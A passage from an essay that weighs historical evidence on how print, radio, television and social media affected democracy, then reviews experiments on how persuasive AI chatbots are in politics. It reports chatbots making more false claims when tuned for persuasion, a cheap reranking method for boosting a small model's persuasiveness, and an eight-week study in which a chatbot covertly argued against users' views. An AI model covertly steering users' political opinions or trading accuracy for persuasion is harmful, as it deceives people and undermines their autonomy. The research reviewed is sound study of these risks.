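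People who use Orben's cycle to dismiss concerns about AI are stretching it. Orben writes mainly about children's wellbeing, not political persuasion. Orben's complaint that research comes too late to guide policy would apply equally to a dangerous technology. Protzko and Schooler try to explain why people fear technologies they didn't grow up with, and explicitly make no claim about whether those technologies do harm. If people raise the alarm about every new medium, we can learn very little from the alarm about any particular one.

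*The Crisis of Democracy* (Crozier, Huntington and Watanuki, 1975), a report to the Trilateral Commission, is a closer precedent because it concerned governability itself and partly blamed television. It repeated a prediction attributed to Willy Brandt, the former West German chancellor, that Western Europe had "only 20 or 30 more years of democracy left in it". Michel Crozier argued that television had broken down the social barriers that Europe's old forms of authority depended on, and that the media no longer allowed governments the time and trust they needed to experiment. Samuel Huntington thought that the half-hour evening news, which American networks introduced in 1963, had helped to undermine the government's authority by dwelling on conflict and violence. He cited surveys, among other evidence, in which people who relied on television for news were more cynical and distrustful,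 even after controls for education and income, though distrustful people may simply have preferred television.

Thirty years later no Western European democracy had become a dictatorship, and Spain, Portugal and Greece had become democracies, so the prediction attributed to Brandt was wrong. Crozier and colleagues had been more guarded, and the commission's director introduced their work as "not a pessimistic document". They had also pointed out that even if earlier pessimism about democracy had been mistaken, the pessimism of 1975 might not be.

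### Print and the wars of religion

Johannes Gutenberg was printing in Mainz by about 1450. Martin Luther's attack on the sale of indulgences spread through Germany in print after 1517, and Catholics and Protestants fought a series of wars over the next 130 years. The worst, the Thirty Years' War, killed several million people. In her Engelsberg Ideas essay *After the Eighth Great Power*, Lisa Klaassen, who researches AI and national security at Oxford, sees this as the start of a pattern opposite to the reassuring one. In her account, the press broke the Catholic Church's monopoly on religious truth, radio let governments centralise public debate, and smartphones fragmented it again. The essay presents this sequence as history and does not test it.

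The economist Jared Rubin tested the link between printing and Protestantism in *Printing and Protestants* (2014). Presses tended to open in rich and literate cities, which might have turned Protestant anyway, so Rubin used each city's distance from Mainz to estimate the effect of the press itself. Early printers guarded their methods and spread outwards from Mainz, which gave nearby cities a head start that had little to do with their religious leanings. Rubin estimated that having a press by 1500 made a city at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1600.

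The estimate would be too high if being near Mainz also helped Protestantism in ways unrelated to printing, for example because Germany's many small states gave reformers more princes to protect them. Venice, one of the great printing centres of Europe, stayed Catholic. Evidence that print spread Protestantism also doesn't show that it caused religious wars. Bohemia fought a religious war from 1419 to 1434, before Gutenberg had printed anything. Print probably helped to divide western Christians, but it was neither necessary nor sufficient for religious war.

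Europe eventually adapted to print. The Peace of Westphalia, which settled much of the religious conflict in central Europe, came in 1648, almost two centuries after the first printing presses.

### Radio and the Nazi vote

In August 1933 Joseph Goebbels said that the Nazis could not have taken power without radio. Historians disagree about whether this was true or propaganda. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) could test the claim in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* because the political content of German radio changed while most of the transmitters stayed in place. Until 1929 stations broadcast little politics. Then the government added pro-government political news and kept the Nazis and Communists off the air. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the Nazis took over the stations.

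Adena and colleagues calculated radio signal strength in more than 900 districts from the terrain and the position and power of the transmitters. They compared changes in the Nazi vote in districts with better and worse reception. Districts with good reception differed from others in many ways, but those differences could not easily explain why better reception was associated with a weaker Nazi performance in 1930 and a stronger one in 1933. In 1928, before the political broadcasts, reception had no detectable effect on the Nazi vote.

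Without radio, the Nazis would have won an estimated 22.3% of the vote in September 1930 instead of the 18.2% they received. In March 1933, after five weeks of Nazi broadcasting, radio added an estimated 2.9 points to the party's share, which was 43.9%. The Nazis and their nationalist allies won about 52%, so radio may have given them their majority. But Hitler already controlled the police and had arrested the Communist leaders, so a slightly worse result might not have stopped him.

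Another measure of such effects is the persuasion rate, the share of the audience that changed its behaviour because of the message. If four voters listened for each radio subscription, the rate was 36.8% for the government's broadcasts in 1930 and 9.8% for the Nazis' in 1933. The two rates are hard to compare because it is easier to put people off a party, where voters who stay at home count as persuaded, than to win them over to another. The poor voters whom the Nazis most wanted to reach also seldom owned a radio.

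Listeners' existing views also mattered. In the later 1930s, places with stronger radio reception had more deportations of Jews, many of which began with a denunciation by a neighbour, and sent more antisemitic letters to a Nazi newspaper. But stronger reception had the opposite effect in towns that had a Jewish community in the fourteenth century and no pogrom during the Black Death. This fits the idea of epistemic vigilance, because people who distrusted the message seem to have reacted against it. But the finding is less reassuring about the future, because the propaganda worked where people were already receptive, and there were many such places.

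### Hate radio in Rwanda

Between April and July 1994, Hutu extremists in Rwanda's government, together with militias and many civilians, killed at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a popular station founded by Hutu hardliners, called for the killing and sometimes named victims. Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, estimated the broadcasts' effect by using Rwanda's hills as a natural experiment. A hill could block the signal to one village while the next had good reception, for reasons unrelated to politics.

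Yanagizawa-Drott compared radio reception in each village with the number of people the courts later prosecuted there, about 509,000 in total. An increase of one standard deviation in RTLM coverage was associated with 12 to 13% more participants, and the station accounted for about 51,000 perpetrators, or 10% of the total. Another station, which did not incite genocide, had no such effect. RTLM also added about 6,000 militia members in villages with reception and 16,000 more as its influence spread through contact between neighbouring villages.

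The political scientist Scott Straus had already cast doubt on the popular image of Rwandans with a machete in one hand and a radio in the other. In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, he tested four guesses about the station's range, and none clearly matched where the killing began first. Most of the killing was over by mid-May, before most of the surviving inflammatory broadcasts aired. In 2002 Straus surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators. Of the 176 who answered whether radio had led them to take part, about 85% said it had not. Perpetrators most commonly said that an official, a local notable or a group of violent men had recruited them in person. Straus concluded that radio had real but marginal effects, chiefly by emboldening and coordinating the hardliners. He repeated that judgment in *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019), after Yanagizawa-Drott's study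 had appeared.

*Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (Danning, 2018) challenged the estimate more directly. People who can receive a station don't necessarily listen to it, and in the typical village only a tenth of the area had reception. When Danning used part of the data to predict violence in the rest, adding radio reception to the model did not improve the predictions. Danning worked for an American free-speech organisation, which has a stake in whether speech causes violence, but the test is fair and makes the figure of 51,000 less certain.

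Even so, Straus and Yanagizawa-Drott disagree less than their conclusions suggest. If radio accounted for 10% of the participants, 90% would have taken part without it. Its influence would be marginal in that sense, even though it involved tens of thousands of killers. If a few emboldened men recruited others, participation would also spread from village to village, as Yanagizawa-Drott found.

Radio helped people who already held power to mobilise the population in Germany in 1933 and in Rwanda in 1994. Both are cases of capture, so they provide little evidence about whether a medium can leave a society too divided for anyone to govern.

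### Partisan television

Television in established democracies has had smaller effects. After Fox News launched in 1996, American cable companies added the conservative channel in some towns before others. *The Fox News Effect* (2007), by Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan, compared the vote in more than 9,000 towns and found that Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more between 1996 and 2000 where Fox was available. Adena and colleagues put Fox's persuasion rate at 12%, slightly higher than their figure for Nazi radio in 1933. Fox's effect on the result was much smaller, partly because few people watched it in 2000. It could still have mattered, since George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes.

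Entertainment television can also affect politics. In *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (2019), Ruben Durante, Paolo Pinotti and Andrea Tesei studied the spread of Silvio Berlusconi's television network across Italy in the early 1980s, when it showed almost nothing but entertainment. Places that received it early gave Berlusconi's party about one percentage point more support when he first stood for office in 1994, and the difference lasted for five elections. An experiment lasting a few weeks could not detect such a delayed effect. Durante and colleagues suggest that heavy viewing as children left people less interested in public life and more receptive to simple rhetoric.

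Other effects fade quickly. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular Fox News viewers to watch its rival CNN for a month in 2020 (*Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, 2025). The viewers changed some of their opinions and learned about events that Fox had hardly covered. When the payments stopped, they mostly went back to Fox, and most of the changes faded.

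### Mobile internet and confidence in government

There is better evidence on how the internet affects governability. Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (2021), combined maps of mobile broadband coverage with surveys of about 840,000 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. As coverage reached a region, approval of the government fell. In Europe, governing parties lost votes, and among opposition parties only populist ones gained them.

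Because coverage did not spread at random, Guriev and colleagues also used the frequency of lightning to separate the effect of the internet from that of economic growth. Lightning damages equipment and slows the building of networks. The result held up. The effect was absent where governments censored the internet, and stronger where they censored the press but left the internet free.

This is probably the best evidence that a new medium can make governing harder across much of the world, but it is poor evidence of manipulation. Mobile internet made people's beliefs about corruption more accurate, as coverage of real scandals such as the Panama Papers reached them. A government that loses support because citizens have found out what it does may deserve to lose it. The populist gains are more ambiguous, because mobile internet carried both accurate news of corruption and exaggerated attacks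 on the whole political class.

### Vaccine scepticism on Facebook

True information can also mislead. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand, in *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook* (2024), examined 13,206 links about COVID-19 vaccines that Americans saw in early 2021. They ran experiments with more than 18,000 people to find out what made a story reduce the intention to get vaccinated. They then predicted each link's effect and multiplied it by the number of people who saw the link.

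Stories that fact-checkers had marked as false did more damage per view than unmarked stories that encouraged doubt about vaccines, but few people saw them. Allen and colleagues estimate that the marked stories lowered intentions to get vaccinated by 0.05 percentage points per user, and the unmarked ones by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much. One of the most widely seen unmarked stories was an accurate newspaper report about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after vaccination. Tens of millions of people saw the headline.

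Across the 233 million American users of Facebook, 2.28 points would be about five million people. That is a prediction about intentions, and some people who hesitated will have had the injection anyway. It also assumes that a headline has the same effect in a busy feed as in an experiment that asks people to read it. Even if the true figure is a fraction of this, the comparison between the two kinds of story matters, because checks for falsehood would have missed nearly all of the effect. Such checks would also miss most of the slant that Giannouris and colleagues found in chatbots' summaries.

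### The 2020 Facebook and Instagram experiments

The strongest evidence for the sceptics comes from the 2020 American election, when Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, let academics change what consenting users saw. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual feed, which an algorithm ranks by predicted interest, with one that showed the newest posts first. Users saw considerably different content and spent less time on the platforms, but after three months their political attitudes were no different from those of a comparison group. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) showed about 23,000 Facebook users roughly a third less content from like-minded sources and found no detectable effect on eight measures of attitudes, including hostility to the other party.

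Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) paid people to leave the platforms for the six weeks before the vote. Users who left Facebook may have become slightly less likely to vote for Trump, but the result did not meet the researchers' own standard of evidence. Effects on polarisation, turnout and the perceived legitimacy of the election were all close to zero. The finding on legitimacy is relevant to loser's consent, because many Trump supporters came to believe that the election had been stolen, and taking individual users off Facebook did not noticeably prevent this.

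These were large, careful experiments, and anyone who thinks social media feeds easily change voters' views has to explain the results. But the experiments had limits. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the standard feed contained less misinformation than usual during the study. The experiments also changed one person's feed at a time. Someone who leaves Facebook still lives among friends, journalists and politicians who use it, and hears the same rumours from them. If social media had changed the whole country's politics, it would have affected both the users who left and those who stayed, so comparing them would have shown no difference.

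The third gap is that the main 2020 experiments all took something away, which may not undo the effects it has already had. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, ran an experiment on X (formerly Twitter) in 2023. Users who switched from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved towards conservative positions on several issues over seven weeks. Users who switched the other way did not move back, apparently because they kept following accounts the algorithm had introduced them to.

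### Why survival is weak evidence

The second step of the argument from precedent, that societies adapted each time, depends on which societies are counted. The Weimar Republic did not cope with radio, and foreign armies had to end the regime that followed. Yet Germany is a stable democracy today and would appear on any list of countries that coped. People in surviving democracies will find few disasters in their own history, because democracies that collapsed are no longer in the group.

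The number of cases is also small. Suppose that the media revolutions so far were print, the mass newspaper, radio, television and the internet, and that none did lasting damage. If each had carried a 20% chance of doing so, there would still have been about a one-in-three chance that none did (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Five good outcomes would therefore rule out a near-certain catastrophe, but not a 20% risk, which most people would consider alarming.

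People also adapted deliberately, often because they took the danger seriously. After 1945 the Allies and West German politicians divided broadcasting among regional public corporations so that no government could take over all of it again. In 1961 the constitutional court stopped Chancellor Konrad Adenauer from setting up a television channel under federal control. Protections like these make the argument from precedent look sound, but citizens would have had less reason to build them if they had relied on that argument.

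Reform could also be slow. Risse, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Past, Present, and Future of Democracy*, describes how American parties in the nineteenth century printed their own ballots, often in newspapers. Voting was public, so a politician could pay for a vote and check that he got it. The Australian colony of Victoria introduced official ballots and private booths in 1856. Massachusetts became the first American state to adopt them statewide in 1888. Most Americans had them by 1896, forty years after Victoria, even though the remedy was simple and could be copied from abroad. It also made voting harder for people who couldn't read.

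Risse also gives a reason for optimism. In its early decades, the American government was so cut off from its vast territory that one historian compared it to being in quarantine. Better postal services and cheaper newspapers ended that isolation and made a large democracy workable. New media have made societies easier to govern as well as harder, and AI could do both.

### Where AI differs

The third step depends on AI resembling earlier media in the ways that matter. The most important difference is that AI can hold a conversation, whereas a newspaper or broadcast gives everyone the same message and cannot answer an objection. In Ohio in 1940, and far more brutally in Rwanda, much of the change in people's behavior came from others talking to them in person. If earlier media were weak because they couldn't converse, evidence of their weakness doesn't apply to AI.

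That may overstate the difference. Lazarsfeld's opinion leaders were influential partly because they were friends and relatives, and the men who recruited killers in Rwanda partly because they had authority and could use their weapons against anyone who refused. A chatbot has no such hold over a stranger, though a companion chatbot might come closer.

AI differs from earlier media in degree when it comes to cost. Print lowered the cost of copying a text, and social media lowered the cost of distributing one. AI lowers the cost of writing a new text for each reader and continuing to reply. None of these savings made it easier to get people's attention.

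The speed at which a new medium spreads matters because laws, habits and research take time to catch up. Americans owned about 6,000 radios in 1922 and 44 million in 1940. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, according to Klaassen's essay in Engelsberg Ideas, although signing up for a free service is a smaller commitment than buying a radio. According to the University of Cambridge, Orben and another researcher argued in the journal *Science* that research on digital technology, including AI, is already too slow for governments to hold companies to account. People had twenty years to learn about radio, so that precedent offers limited reassurance if AI changes every few months.

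Concentrated ownership, by contrast, has a precedent, although the few companies behind the main chatbots compete with one another, unlike the radio stations in Hitler's Germany. The measured effects on votes were mostly small where rival sources were plentiful, as in Ohio in 1940 or on American cable television, and larger where one side controlled the channel. The Weimar government was the first to use German radio for politics, and it shut its opponents out, which held the Nazi vote down for three years. Hitler then took over the same stations and turned them to his advantage within five weeks.

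## Experiments that measure one conversation with a persuasive AI

The claim that AI can change minds is the easiest part of the argument to test. In most experiments, researchers pay people to rate online how much they agree with a political statement before and after a chat. They randomly assign each person either to a chatbot instructed to argue for one side or to a control group, which usually chats with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The control group is necessary because people's answers change slightly when they are asked the same question twice.

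Kobi Hackenburg, of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, led three of the main studies. The largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Participants needed only two exchanges to earn their fee but averaged seven, over about nine minutes. The chatbots shifted their views by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale.

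### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

A conversation with a model was 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. This supports the idea that AI differs from print and broadcasting because it can reply. However, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

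Hackenburg and colleagues also varied the models, their training and their instructions:

| Change | Extra shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power used in training | 1.6 |
| Sending the draft reply that a second model predicts will persuade best (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
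| Giving the model information about the listener | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably about the same size, so the 3.5-point difference between them came from how OpenAI trained the model after its initial training. That difference is larger than Hackenburg and colleagues would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

In the second row, a model trained on about 56,000 earlier conversations scored at least a dozen draft replies at each turn, and the chatbot sent the highest-scoring one. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, the same as the older GPT-4o. A group with a modest budget could therefore build a persuasive chatbot and ignore any limits that large companies put on theirs. With all the methods combined, the estimated shift was 15.9 points, and 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start.

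### Voters and campaign advertisements

Opinions about presidential candidates should be harder to change than opinions about policy. In a *Nature* study by Hause Lin and colleagues, reviewed in Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump, according to one of the researchers, quoted by the news service Science in Poland.

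The shifts were much larger elsewhere. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?* reports shifts of about 10 points before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and of 10 to 14 points on whether to legalise psychedelic drugs, the subject of a Massachusetts ballot measure. Americans had heard a lot about Harris and Trump and probably very little about psychedelics policy, which may explain part of the difference.

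Nature Asia (2025) notes that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. The results therefore apply to overt persuasion, and don't show what would happen if a chatbot slipped political arguments into a conversation about something else.

The effects that Lin and colleagues measured in the United States were about four times as large as those of political advertisements in earlier experiments. But those experiments had different participants and settings, so *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots and advertisements directly, testing seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in two experiments with 19,145 people. One issue was whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. A video of 30 to 60 seconds raised the share in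 favour by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3.

On the minimum wage, the chatbots led 13.6 to 5.9, but that comparison is weaker because a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page, and Chen and colleagues had to adjust a figure from an earlier study instead. Even in the immigration comparison, the chatbots took more of people's time. The typical chatbot wrote 614 words over seven turns, which takes several minutes to read and answer, while the video achieved two-thirds of the effect in a minute or less. A campaign that has to compete for people's time might still prefer the video.

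The second experiment, in November 2025, compared newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted opinion by 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. The chatbots almost never refused to argue for their assigned side.

### AI against human experts

Linch relied on a laboratory result to place AI between professional and peak human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) now gives a fuller version of that result, from four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included ordinary survey participants, canvassers, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers worked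 for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers.

| Persuader | Number of people | Shift compared with the control group, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
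| AI held to human speed and length | – | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | – | about 13 |

During eight hours of coaching, debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and read what the AI would have written at any point. They improved by about one point, which could have been chance. No individual did better than the AI's average once Hackenburg and colleagues allowed for luck. Among people who had opposed a policy beforehand, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, against 24 to 34% after talking to a human.

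When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it lost its lead and tied with the coached debaters. Without those limits, the AI had written 294 words in under a second, whereas debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply.

The AI therefore won by writing more, and the set-up made it harder for humans to write as much. They couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing while they waited for an answer. A canvasser with a file of good replies would probably do better, and one with an AI to draft them might do much better. The humans were also talking to strangers by text, so the result is weak evidence about how persuasive a politician would be in person, or a friend whose opinion the listener already trusts.

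A fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to a canvasser increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and talking to the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. Giving away part of a bonus you have just received is easier than signing up for a monthly payment, so the AI's threefold advantage might not carry over to ordinary fundraising.

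### Many facts, delivered fast

Hackenburg's two studies of opinions suggest the same mechanism. The most persuasive chatbots made the most factual claims, while those that told stories or appealed to the listener's moral values were less persuasive. In the *Science* experiments, each additional claim was associated with a further opinion shift of about 0.3 points. In the contest with experts, the unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. The number of claims predicted almost 90% of the variation in persuasiveness across the groups of humans and AIs.

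A longer list of facts might be more persuasive for several reasons. Each fact might add a little weight, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. People might also take the length of the list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the facts themselves. The first two would be fairly ordinary reasoning, but the third is a shortcut that a manipulator could exploit. Hackenburg and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations.

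The number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' average from about 3 claims per conversation to between 4 and 5, yet they tied with an AI that made 12. These human experts evidently persuaded more per claim, perhaps because they chose better ones. Additional claims also seem to have diminishing returns. At 0.3 points per claim, the unrestricted AI's 25 extra claims would have added 7.5 points, but its actual advantage over the restricted version was 4.2.

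A more serious difficulty comes from Chen and colleagues, who copied the *Science* study's instruction to use facts and evidence and found that it made no difference on average. It made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0. Conversations that cited more sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. Larger shifts occurred in conversations where the chatbot suggested an action, such as calling a state representative, but this may be because a chatbot is more likely to suggest action to someone it is already persuading. The result for the instruction is stronger evidence, because Chen and colleagues assigned it at random. Telling a chatbot to use facts evidently doesn't make every model more persuasive, even if fact-heavy chatbots often do well.

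### More claims, less accuracy

Automated checks, which agreed closely with professional fact-checkers on a sample, rated 81% of the chatbots' claims in the *Science* experiments as accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%, while its claims rose from fewer than 10 per conversation to more than 25. People therefore heard at least twice as many true claims and at least four times as many false ones.

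The falsehoods were probably a by-product of the demand for more claims. Hackenburg and colleagues explicitly told one model to invent information, and it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Still, across all the conditions, false claims gave no extra persuasive advantage once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

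Listeners do not seem to have penalized false claims either. In the contest with experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no connection with whether listeners felt their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). People also felt they had learned just as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. This is some evidence against Mercier's view that people are good at screening what they hear. A defender could reply that vigilance relies on background knowledge, and few people know enough about the details of a policy to spot a wrong figure. But many political decisions depend on such details.

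Lin and colleagues told their chatbots to stick to the facts, yet in every country those supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones. David Rand, a senior author of both the *Nature* and *Science* papers, told AIhub (*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction*, 2026) that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission", as the tax chatbot would by presenting only the truths that favor one side.

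### Why personal data adds little

Tailoring arguments to the listener, as many people worry AI will do with voters, made models only slightly more persuasive in the *Science* experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models the listener's starting opinion and reasons for it, plus age, gender, party and other details in some versions. They also trained models on such data. These methods added 0.43 points on average, and none added more than one point. Argyle and colleagues likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly better than generic ones.

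One experiment suggests the opposite. EPFL's *AI's new power of persuasion* reports that, in a set of short debates, people who faced GPT-4 with access to their personal details had 81.7% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's view than people who faced a human. If half of those debating a human had moved, that would mean about 65% of those debating GPT-4 did. Without the personal details, GPT-4 still did better than humans, but by far less. The experiment was much smaller than the *Science* study, which is a reason to give it less weight.

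Tailoring can only help if different people respond to different arguments, and *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, the paper behind the debate result, acknowledges that researchers dispute how much they do. A chatbot may also not need personal data in advance, because a listener who asks "but what about small businesses?" shows it what to address next. These experiments don't test a companion chatbot that someone has talked to for years, whose advantage would come from trust as much as from data.

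### From opinions to actions

A change of opinion matters less to a society if nobody acts on it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. Talking with an AI for about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 in the second.

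The chatbots that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. In the second experiment, giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting people to sign, raising the share who signed by 16.2 percentage points. A chatbot free to combine strategies, including emotional appeals and helping people plan what to do, raised it by 23.7 points. Effects on opinions and on signing were almost uncorrelated, but with only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, a modest relationship could have gone undetected.

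Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who already had. This matters for loser's consent because a chatbot would not have to convince anyone that an election was stolen if it could get people who already thought so to act. However, signing a petition takes a minute and carries no risk, and nobody has shown that the same methods would get people to join street protests.

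### When people argue back

How much people resist an AI's persuasion depends partly on what they think they are talking to. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT talk to 2,144 Americans about an economic belief that most economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources on the other side of politics. The strongest version of this message included a photograph of Sam Altman with a politician from the opposing party.

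That warning reduced the change in belief by 28%. Of the people who saw it, 22% abandoned their original belief completely, compared with 34% of those who didn't. The study had no group that didn't talk to ChatGPT, and some people might have answered differently the second time anyway, so the warning may have removed more than 28% of the true effect. People who saw the warning stayed engaged, writing more and arguing more than those who didn't.

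The warning worked whether or not it was fair, so politicians who attack chatbots as biased may protect their supporters from manipulation, but they would also make those supporters harder to reach with accurate corrections.

Believing that they are talking to a machine can also make people easier to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed that they were talking to a person. Those who believed that they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more. Many thought there was little point in trying to change an AI's opinion, because it could not really hold one or give one up. People may be less restrained when they discuss a more contentious subject, such as abortion.

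This complicates the tie between debaters and the restricted AI. Nobody told those participants whether they were talking to a human, but a 294-word reply in under a second strongly suggests an AI. Listeners rated the restricted AI as 7.5 points more human-like. It may have lost some of its persuasiveness because people argued with it as they would with a person, not only because it had less room for facts.

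People also respond unevenly, which an average doesn't show. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people for their opinion after every message from GPT-5. About half barely changed their opinions, while the others changed a lot early on and then moved partway back. This analysis included only 84 people, but if the pattern holds, an average shift of 10 points means a shift closer to 20 points for half the audience and almost none for the rest.

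### How long the effect lasts

In the *Science* study, between 36 and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the effect they measured remained after a similar interval. These fractions are fairly large, given that participants had spent only minutes with the chatbot and then gone back to their usual news and friends.

The longest follow-up was in the contest with experts, where Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had become too small to detect. In the donation experiment, participants received another £1 after about four and a half months, and those who had talked to the AI were no longer noticeably more generous than the others.

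Most of the fading seems to happen early. About a seventh of the effect was left after ten months, whereas almost none would have been if people had lost 60% of the remaining effect every month. A lasting change also makes it less likely that participants had only been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. But 1.9 points is a small change for a quarter of an hour of someone's full attention. These experiments don't show whether a tenth conversation would add to the effect of the first or only restore what had faded.

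### What one conversation cannot show

Everyone in these studies had agreed to take part and was being paid, whereas a voter at home can close the chat. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most research of this kind forces exposure and doesn't examine whether people see political outreach by AI as legitimate. If a tenth of a country's voters had one conversation as effective as those in the contest with experts, average opinion would move by about 1.3 points at first and by 0.2 after several months. The people who agreed to talk might also be the ones who already liked the message.

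The participants also heard from only one side, whereas in an election they would hear from both. The American results suggest that if each campaign's chatbot reached the other's supporters, Harris voters would move towards Trump and Trump voters towards Harris, bringing the two camps closer together. If people chose their own side's chatbot instead, there would be fewer minds to change, but the petition experiments suggest that more people might act on what they already believed. The outcome depends on who talks to which chatbot, which the researchers decided by random assignment.

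The experiments also changed people one at a time, as the Facebook studies did. If a chatbot moved millions of people at once, politicians would adjust their positions and journalists would report on it, which could magnify the effect or provoke a reaction against it. Nobody in these studies had to reach a decision with anyone else. We also can't tell from a rating out of 100 whether a person who moves 10 points on the minimum wage after hearing 15 true claims and 10 false ones will vote more or less wisely than before.

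## Field experiments and records of how people use chatbots

In laboratory experiments, researchers pay people to discuss a subject the researchers chose, whereas most of what people ask chatbots at home has nothing to do with politics. So an AI could out-persuade expert humans, as Hackenburg found, and still have few chances to persuade anyone politically. But people also use the same chatbot for months and may come to trust it, and if they do, experiments based on a single chat with an unfamiliar chatbot would underestimate its influence.

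### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested both possibilities in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot with most of the features of ChatGPT or Claude, including web search and voice, and emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. About 4,400 enrolled. Those who already used AI could import their settings and preferences from their usual chatbot. For four weeks, participants used the new chatbot for paid tasks such as planning a trip, and their trust in it rose slightly.

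Velez and colleagues then divided 3,160 of these people at random. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of them had a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone, whether or not they work. The chatbot was to add a sentence or two when a natural opening came up, at most once per conversation. The other 1,738 used the same chatbot without the instruction. Velez and colleagues assigned 632 of this second group to have one conversation, during the final survey, with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of UBI, as in a typical laboratory study, and 514 of the 632 took the survey.

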